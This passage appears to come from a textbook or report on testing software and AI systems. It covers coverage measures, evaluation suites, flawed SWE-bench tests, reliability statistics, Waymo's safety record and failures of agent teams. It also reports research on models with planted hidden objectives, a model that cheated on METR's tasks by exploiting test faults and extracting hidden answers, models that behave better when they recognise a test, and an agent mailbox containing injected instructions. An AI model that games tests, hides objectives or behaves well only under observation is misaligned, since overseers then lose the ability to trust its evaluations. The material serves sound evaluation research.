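Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For conventional software, they often measure code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute. Statement coverage is the share of lines executed, branch coverage is the share of condition outcomes, and path coverage is the share of possible routes through the program.

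Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage. A test can't find a fault in a line it never executes, but it can execute a faulty line and still pass. For example, a tester might check the four-rule spam filter with the typing error in rule 3 by trying a friend's message and three messages from strangers: one with the word "prize", one with five links and one with no links. These messages execute every line, branch and path, and all four verdicts are right, because the error affects only messages with exactly three links. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) traces this criticism of coverage to Elaine Weyuker's research in the early 1980s.

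Learning-based testing aims to cover the program's behaviour. A tool builds a simple model of the program from the tests so far, looks for inputs on which the model and the program may differ, runs the program on them and updates the model. It stops when new tests no longer change the model. This is a better reason for stopping than code coverage gives, but somebody still has to decide whether the behaviour it finds is correct.

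Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, since classifying a single message runs every line of the toy filter's inference code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The paper's tool combined neuron coverage with differential testing by searching for inputs that both activated many neurons and made several networks trained for the same job disagree.

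Full neuron coverage can be as easy to reach as full code coverage. In the toy filter, a stranger's message with two links and the word "prize" activates h1, and a friend's message with one link activates h2. The filter classifies both correctly and neuron coverage is 100%, but it still misclassifies the raffle message. Larger networks have far more neurons to activate, but many are polysemantic, so testing one with a message about a raffle reveals little about what it does in a message about a hotel.

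Experiments have given testers little reason to rely on neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues took existing programs that search for inputs a network gets wrong and added a reward for activating more neurons. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to favour particular answers. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that the faults found in earlier work probably came from the search for misleading inputs, not from the high coverage. These results don't rule out a better measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested.

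### Evaluation suites and model graders

Developers of large models mostly rely on evaluation suites, which are large collections of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Alenezi describes such a suite as a new form of specification with three parts: a set of examples, a list of measures and a threshold for each measure. For a spam filter, the examples might be 10,000 labelled messages, and the filter might have to catch at least 95% of the spam, block no more than one in 1,000 legitimate messages and take less than a tenth of a second per message. A new version is acceptable if it meets all three thresholds, allowing for sampling error.

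Some requirements are easier to check than the correctness of an answer. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes an assistant that answers questions about using a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment a patient should receive, it ought to refuse, even if it could give a medically correct answer. A tester can check for a refusal without knowing any medicine. Zhou recommends separate sets of tests for factual errors, advice outside the assistant's purpose, leaks of private data, bias, changes after an update, and deliberate misuse. Repeating the tests after updates is important because the model's supplier may change the model while the product's code stays the same.

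Open-ended answers, such as a summary of an email, are harder to score because no single text is the right one. Developers increasingly use a model grader, a second model that receives the task, the answer and a list of criteria, and returns a score. For an email about a meeting, the criteria might be that the summary gives the date of the meeting and mentions nobody who isn't in the email. A grader can mark thousands of answers overnight, but its mistakes affect the results.

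Cho and colleagues had this problem with a much simpler grader, a small language model that scored how similar two answers were. In the question-answering tests, 31% of the false alarms arose because the grader treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different answers.

Testers can check a grader with the same methods as any other model. They can compare its scores with people's scores on a few hundred answers. If its task is to choose the better of two answers, they can swap their order and check that it chooses the same one. Agreement with people is useful only if the people are right, and a grader that resembles the model under test may miss the same errors.

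### Searching for planted behaviour

An evaluation suite tests for problems that somebody has thought of. To look for others, an auditor has to explore the model, and then nobody knows how much the exploration missed. Researchers can measure this by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For instance, the model's training documents included the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective.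 The fourth team could only send it prompts, and failed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data.

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than black-box access, though one team's failure can't show that the task was impossible with black-box access alone. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

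Auditing by teams of experts is slow, so researchers now build agents to do some of the work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing such agents. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. The paper also compares auditing tools by changing which ones its own investigator agent can choose from. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited.

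The difficulty of auditing depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A success rate from such an experiment therefore applies to behaviour planted in a particular way. Nobody knows which of these methods, if any, produces models that resemble those whose faults arose by accident.

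### Faulty tests for coding models

Code seems to avoid the oracle problem, because a program can run tests to decide whether the code works. SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, relies on such tests. Each task is a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. It succeeds if the code then passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the original repair, along with older tests for features that should still work. The model doesn't see any of these tests.

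The project's tests were written for one particular repair, so they can reject others that are equally good. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that had passed this review. An OpenAI model had failed to solve these 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers then examined each one.

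| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions |
| Tests check for features nobody asked for | 18.8% | The description covers one problem, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for the model, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set of 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The choice of tasks also made overly strict tests more likely to be found than lax ones, since a test that accepted bad repairs would rarely have caused a consistent failure.

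Some models solved tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter at about that version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one repair word for word. The models' training data had evidently included some of the answers, so their scores partly measured memory.

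OpenAI rejects the benchmark and competes with the companies whose models it questioned, but Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points of the 80.3% score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be due to tests that accept incomplete work, and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped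 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

This audit also compared model graders with people. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher then judged 200 of the tasks broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken. The two reviews agreed fairly well on the kinds of flaw (74% overlap), but the engineers named tests that accept incomplete work as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. This difference is worrying for an auditor because such tests let bad code through.

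The engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews weren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, and any broken tasks among those would raise the total.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with sound tasks, a score depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

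The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

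| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour and differ only in the scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate is so uncertain.

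METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also thinks that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different numbers. METR concluded that the model's ability in software and research was not far beyond that of the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

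## How much a record of passed tests can show

A system can pass every test and still fail in cases too rare to have turned up yet, even when every test is sound and everyone accepts the scoring rule. A short calculation shows how common those failures could be.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one use. If testers pick n uses at random and independently of one another, the system passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that such a record still allows, we can set this probability to 5%:

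```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n
```

The 3 is a rounded logarithm, since ln 0.05 = −2.996. After 3,000 passes in a row, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular system is good enough. A system that failed more than once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

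| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests | Failures a day in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

The tests would almost certainly expose the worst of these systems, but they would barely distinguish the best two. A service with a billion uses a day could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail a million times a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take three billion passed tests.

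A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a different system, so strictly the count starts again from zero. Similar tests provide less evidence. If a tester writes 30 emails and makes 100 trivial variations of each, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 would, which would give a bound of 10%.

The rule is unnecessary when testers can try every input, as they can with the toy spam filter's 404 inputs. It applies when the tests are a sample, as any feasible tests of Dijkstra's multiplier would have been. The calculation doesn't depend on the system's internals, so the limit is the same for conventional software and learned systems. If testers had drawn the 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu at random and none had failed, the bound would have been two failures per million encounters, whether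 the advisories came from the lookup table or the networks.

### A million years of testing

Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Such a system fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testers should expect to run it for that long to see one failure. Running several copies at once divides the time between them.

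| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is a poor basis for an estimate. Under the 3/n rule, reaching 95% confidence from a test without failures would take three times as long.

A program's faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, and its failures look random only because the situations that trigger them arise unpredictably. Testers can therefore sometimes save time by skipping the gaps between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that makes one decision a month would take only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so there are no gaps to skip, and judging whether an output is right often takes longer than producing it.

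Engineers also repair programs as they test them. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and uses it to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the rate by about four, so the program would be good enough after 23 repairs. However, each remaining bug takes longer to appear than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system that takes one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times the speed of real use, the wait would still be 19 to 66 years.

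Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams could write a program from the same specification, and a voter could take the majority answer. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion:

```
P(at least two wrong) ≈ 3p² = 3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12
```

At one input a second, this is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour, calculated from error rates that testers can measure. If we don't assume that the three programs fail independently, their combined failure probability could be from zero to about 1% an hour.

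Testing for independence takes too long as well. Suppose two versions of a program each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ an hour. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours, but they might do so once in 10⁷ hours because the teams that write them tend to make the same mistakes. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure in either case. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, but those versions were unreliable enough for joint failures to show up. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence but can never confirm it for programs that hardly ever fail.

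### Evidence from outside the tests

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other kinds of evidence could fill the gap, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They treated a test record as something that changes an engineer's prior belief. If the engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is:

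```
P = t / (t + s)
```

A thousand clean hours justify even odds on another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million.

An engineer with good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief. In the simplest version of the calculation, someone who gives the system even odds of surviving a million hours, and then observes a thousand hours without a failure, should now give it even odds of surviving 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of the confidence comes from the earlier reasons.

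Littlewood and Strigini considered what evidence besides tests could justify confidence in a program. The team's previous products may have worked well, but the new one differs from them. Careful development presumably helps, but nobody has measured how much it lowers the failure rate. A proof can exclude whole classes of fault, but its specification or assumptions may be wrong, and a claim of 10⁻⁹ would require showing that this risk is also tiny. They thought that combining such evidence could justify somewhat more confidence than tests alone, but not nearly enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. They preferred designs that rely less on the software, for example by providing a simpler backup.

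This reasoning applies to any kind of software, but the evidence available besides tests differs. The developers of seL4 could add a proof and a readable design to their tests. An auditor of a large network usually has only fragments of either, and so has to rely more on the test record.

### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars need much less reliability than the aircraft Butler and Finelli considered, because human drivers set the standard, but they are still hard to test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

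| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

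The 275 million figure comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The second row's figure is larger because counts of rare events fluctuate. If x deaths are expected, the actual number typically varies by about √x, and the estimate comes within 20% of the truth only when x is at least 96. The third row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over 11 billion miles, the safer cars would have about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 for human drivers.

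A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest mileage given for deaths and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate this kind of safety by test-driving before release. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputed estimates in the billions of miles. Young criticised the models from RAND (where Kalra and Paddock worked), Mobileye and Volvo, and calculated that millions of miles would typically be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" standard for fatal crashes. For Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes, Young still arrived at 1.9 billion. The estimates may differ partly because they answer different questions. Vision Zero is a policy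 that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, and Kalra and Paddock's own figure for a fleet that kills nobody is 275 million miles, while showing a 20% improvement takes many more.

### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States. This is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, and slightly less than the smallest figure for deaths. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have on the same kinds of road in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

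| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The first row has only three crashes, but the difference from the human figure is too large to be luck. A fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance in the long run would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and even nine would be 84% below the human figure. Detecting a large difference takes much less driving than detecting the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock used as their example.

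These figures come from Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. For all reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

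The two analyses aren't entirely independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, also relied on researchers to read each report and judge whether a person would have called the police.

Several other explanations for Waymo's low rates seem too weak. People don't report all their crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Empty cars might also lower the injury count, because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction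 in crashes that set off an airbag is the same 82%. The average human driver may also have an older car with fewer safety features. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. It does not yet support the same claim about deaths. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be slightly too short to show a lower death rate. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to compare them.

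The record also does not establish the safety of any particular version of the software, because Waymo pools all its driverless miles, including those that older versions drove. A new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show from its own record that it has such crashes no more often than human drivers do. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance within weeks, but only after the version is released.

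### Uses that the tests leave out

The 3/n bound assumes that future uses resemble the tests. If a fraction f of future uses involves conditions that the tests never included, the record places no limit on failures there, and the bound becomes:

```
p < f + (1 - f) × 3/n
```

With 3,000 passes and f = 1%, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, so almost all of the remaining risk lies in the untested 1%. If the tests included those conditions in proportion, 30 of the 3,000 would cover them, and 30 passes would limit the failure rate there only to 10%.

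Waymo's figures leave out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, saying its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo had already suspended its freeway service there over safety concerns. Its good record on surface streets could not have ruled this problem out. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars also drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the cities in the record have little or no snow.

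The bound also assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but a spammer chooses them. Suppose a spam filter lets through one unwanted message in a million. A spammer who can send ten variations a second to a test account will find one that gets through in about 28 hours on average, even by guessing at random. The spammer can then send that message to everyone, and the filter will let every copy through. Searches that learn from each failed attempt are usually much quicker. A clean record on randomly chosen tests is therefore weak evidence of security, for conventional programs as well as networks.

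### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into conventional software, but a language model may acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

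In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed this reasoning, covert actions became less common if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement.

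Anthropic tried a more direct measurement on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month. Its researchers identified patterns inside the network that were active when a situation seemed artificial, and suppressed them while the model took the tests. In some cases it then misbehaved more often. Suppressing a pattern can affect a model in other ways, so the result doesn't give an exact rate of misbehaviour in real use, but it suggests the ordinary test scores were too favourable.

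If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests and behaves well in them only for that reason, just the other 300 provide evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Even this is optimistic, because the tests it fails to recognise may not be typical of real use. The model's written reasoning cannot be relied on to reveal every test it recognised, since a model need not mention everything that influences its answer. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant flaws in a network that no efficient test of its behaviour will find.

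### Learning about rare failures sooner

Real use can serve as the test, as it has for Waymo. The system is then tested on the inputs it has to handle, and a model's ability to distinguish tests from use can't skew the results. Engineers can limit the risk by first running a new version in the background on real inputs while the old version still makes the decisions. A popular service also collects evidence quickly. With a billion uses a day, three days without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a billion.

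Real use is good evidence of reliability only if somebody notices the failures. A car crash is hard to miss, but the intended recipient of a lost email may never learn that it was sent. If people notice and report only one failure in 100, three billion uses without a complaint limit the estimated failure rate to at most one in ten million, which still allows 100 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Relying on real use also exposes the public to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

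Staged release reduces that risk by increasing the number of users gradually. After n uses without a failure, the 3/n bound implies up to 3m/n expected failures in the next m uses. If a developer doubles the total number of uses at each stage, m = n and the bound is three expected failures in the next stage. It rises to 300 if the next stage is 100 times as large as the record so far. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for a similar reason, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. A staged release can still miss a fault that appears only under heavy load, or an attacker who waits until the system has enough users to be worth attacking.

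Stress tests save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in every million miles. If a car handles 3,000 simulated cases of this kind without a collision, its failure rate in that situation is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the frequency gives a rate below one such collision per billion miles. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take three billion miles without such a collision. Waymo has done something similar by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

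The calculation about the child is right only if the frequency is right, the simulation is realistic, and someone thought of the situation. A long series of successful tests with children doesn't show how the system handles construction zones. Stress tests can't produce an overall failure rate unless the list of dangerous situations is complete.

Extrapolation uses more of the information in each test. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a system came to failing, but a language model assigns a probability to an unwanted answer even when it gives a good one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities over a limited number of prompts and used the highest ones to predict the highest probability among many more prompts. Their forecasts held up for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts, the same ratio as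 a million tests to a billion uses.

Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability-growth models applies here too, because nobody can check the curve where failures are too rare to observe. Extrapolation also works only if the highest probabilities among ordinary prompts give some indication of how the model would respond to rarer ones. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, the probability of misbehaviour may be close to zero for every prompt without it, in which case the forecast will be low however many of those prompts the tester tries.

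## When every part passes and the system still fails

Some accidents happen while every part of a system does what its designers asked, so testing the parts would not have prevented them. Dijkstra's formula P = p^N leaves these accidents out because it assumes that correct parts make a correct whole.

### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because people can improvise when a timetable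 goes wrong.

Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, since every new part can interact with all the others. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

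The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), argues that an accident can happen even when no part fails. She treats safety as a matter of control. A system has to obey certain constraints, such as never stopping a lander's engines in the air, and an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them. Often a controller, whether a person or a program, acts sensibly on a false picture of the situation. Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow, because engineers can look for missing constraints while designing the system.

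### Mars Polar Lander

One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software was supposed to stop the descent engines on contact. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the probable cause. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and tests showed that unfolding could produce a false touchdown signal. The software required two readings in a row to filter out momentary signals, but the false signal could last for both readings.

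In simplified form, the program worked like this:

```
if a leg sensor shows contact twice in a row:   touched_down = true
if altitude is below 40 m and touched_down:     stop the engines
```

When the lander reached 40 metres, `touched_down` would already have been true, so the engines would have stopped immediately. Dr. Dobb's magazine puts the impact speed at 22 metres a second, about 50 miles an hour. Resetting `touched_down` to false at 40 metres would have prevented the crash, but a reader who didn't know how the legs behaved had little reason to suspect those lines.

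The legs worked normally, and engineers knew about the false signals. It is less clear whether the software met its requirements. According to Dr. Dobb's, the programmers were required to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor any test plan called for a check that the software was immune to them. Checking the legs and the software separately, each against its written requirements, would not have revealed the problem. We could still blame the program, the requirement or the test plan, but after most accidents someone can name a part that would have prevented the accident by behaving differently.

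A test of the whole sequence could have revealed the fault. Engineers tested the lander as a system, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signals didn't show up. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the full leg-deployment test. The review board found the evidence for this explanation compelling, but had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes.

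### Five assumptions that agents break

The lander's designers at least decided in advance which parts would exchange which signals, whereas an agent chooses its tools and their order during the run. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five mismatches between classical testing and such agents. Suppose, for example, that an agent manages someone's email and calendar and books their travel.

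| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What might happen with the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | Asked twice to arrange a meeting, the agent checks the calendar first in one run and writes to the guests first in the other |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, and of a limited set of connections, support claims about the whole | The search tool returns the ten newest messages, as its manual promises, and the model summarises them correctly. The eleventh message cancels the trip, so the agent books a hotel for nothing |
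| Specification | Engineers can state the requirements exactly | The owner says "ask me before anything important", and the agent accepts a €60 cancellation fee without asking |
| Environment | Testers can reproduce the conditions of use | Testers wrote every message in the test mailbox. In the real one, a stranger's message contains instructions meant for the agent |
| Time | A system that passes before release remains acceptable | In January the agent saves the accountant's address. The accountant changes firms in June, and the agent later sends tax papers to the old firm |

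Testers can reduce some of these problems. Both runs in the first row may be acceptable, so comparing one with a recording of the other would raise a false alarm. A tester can instead check a rule that every good run must follow, for instance that the agent checks the calendar before confirming a time. A fixed limit, such as no payment above €50 without approval, can replace part of the vague instruction about important decisions.

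Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that several of the mismatches are old. Engineers of vehicles and industrial machines, for example, have long dealt with changing surroundings. Three features of agents make the problems worse. Nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to an agent. Its parts often communicate in ordinary language, whose meaning can shift without causing an error. Its memory makes its behaviour depend on everything that happened before. Component tests are still useful for parts with stable inputs and outputs, like the search tool.

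A medical example from the same paper shows how the mismatches can combine. A patient reports a new symptom after an operation. The agent retrieves a kidney test that is 105 minutes old, although the example's policy allows at most 60. It classifies the symptom as routine discomfort, drafts a change to the patient's medication and alerts nobody. The follow-up then reaches the nurses with low priority and misses the change of shift. Each part could pass its own tests, because the retrieved record is valid, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well. Mirto and colleagues constructed this case and its time limits, so it is not evidence that such a failure has occurred.

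They also reviewed the research on checking agents and other autonomous systems, and sorted 262 papers by main subject. Of these, 105 were about behaviour, mostly measured by success on benchmark tasks. Another 61 were about safety, 47 about systems of several agents, 35 about regulation, and only 14 about whether a system stays acceptable over time. These counts do not measure how often each kind of failure happens. One reviewer chose all the papers, and a second put only 10 of them in the last group. Two-thirds of the papers studied agents in simulated surroundings and about a fifth in real ones, so there is relatively little evidence on the environment mismatch.

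### How teams of agents fail

Some developers divide a task among several language-model agents that work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interaction can make an agent's known failures more or less common and can also create new ones. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Between 41% and 86.7% of the runs failed, depending on the framework. The researchers identified 14 types of failure and sorted them into three groups.

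| Group | Approximate share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats a step it has finished, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Between agents | 32% | An agent withholds information that another one needs |
| Verification | 24% | The team stops without checking its result, or a checking agent approves a wrong one |

In one run, the agent in charge of a phone app found the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervising agent, so the login kept failing. Each agent had a sensible job, and together they had the information they needed.

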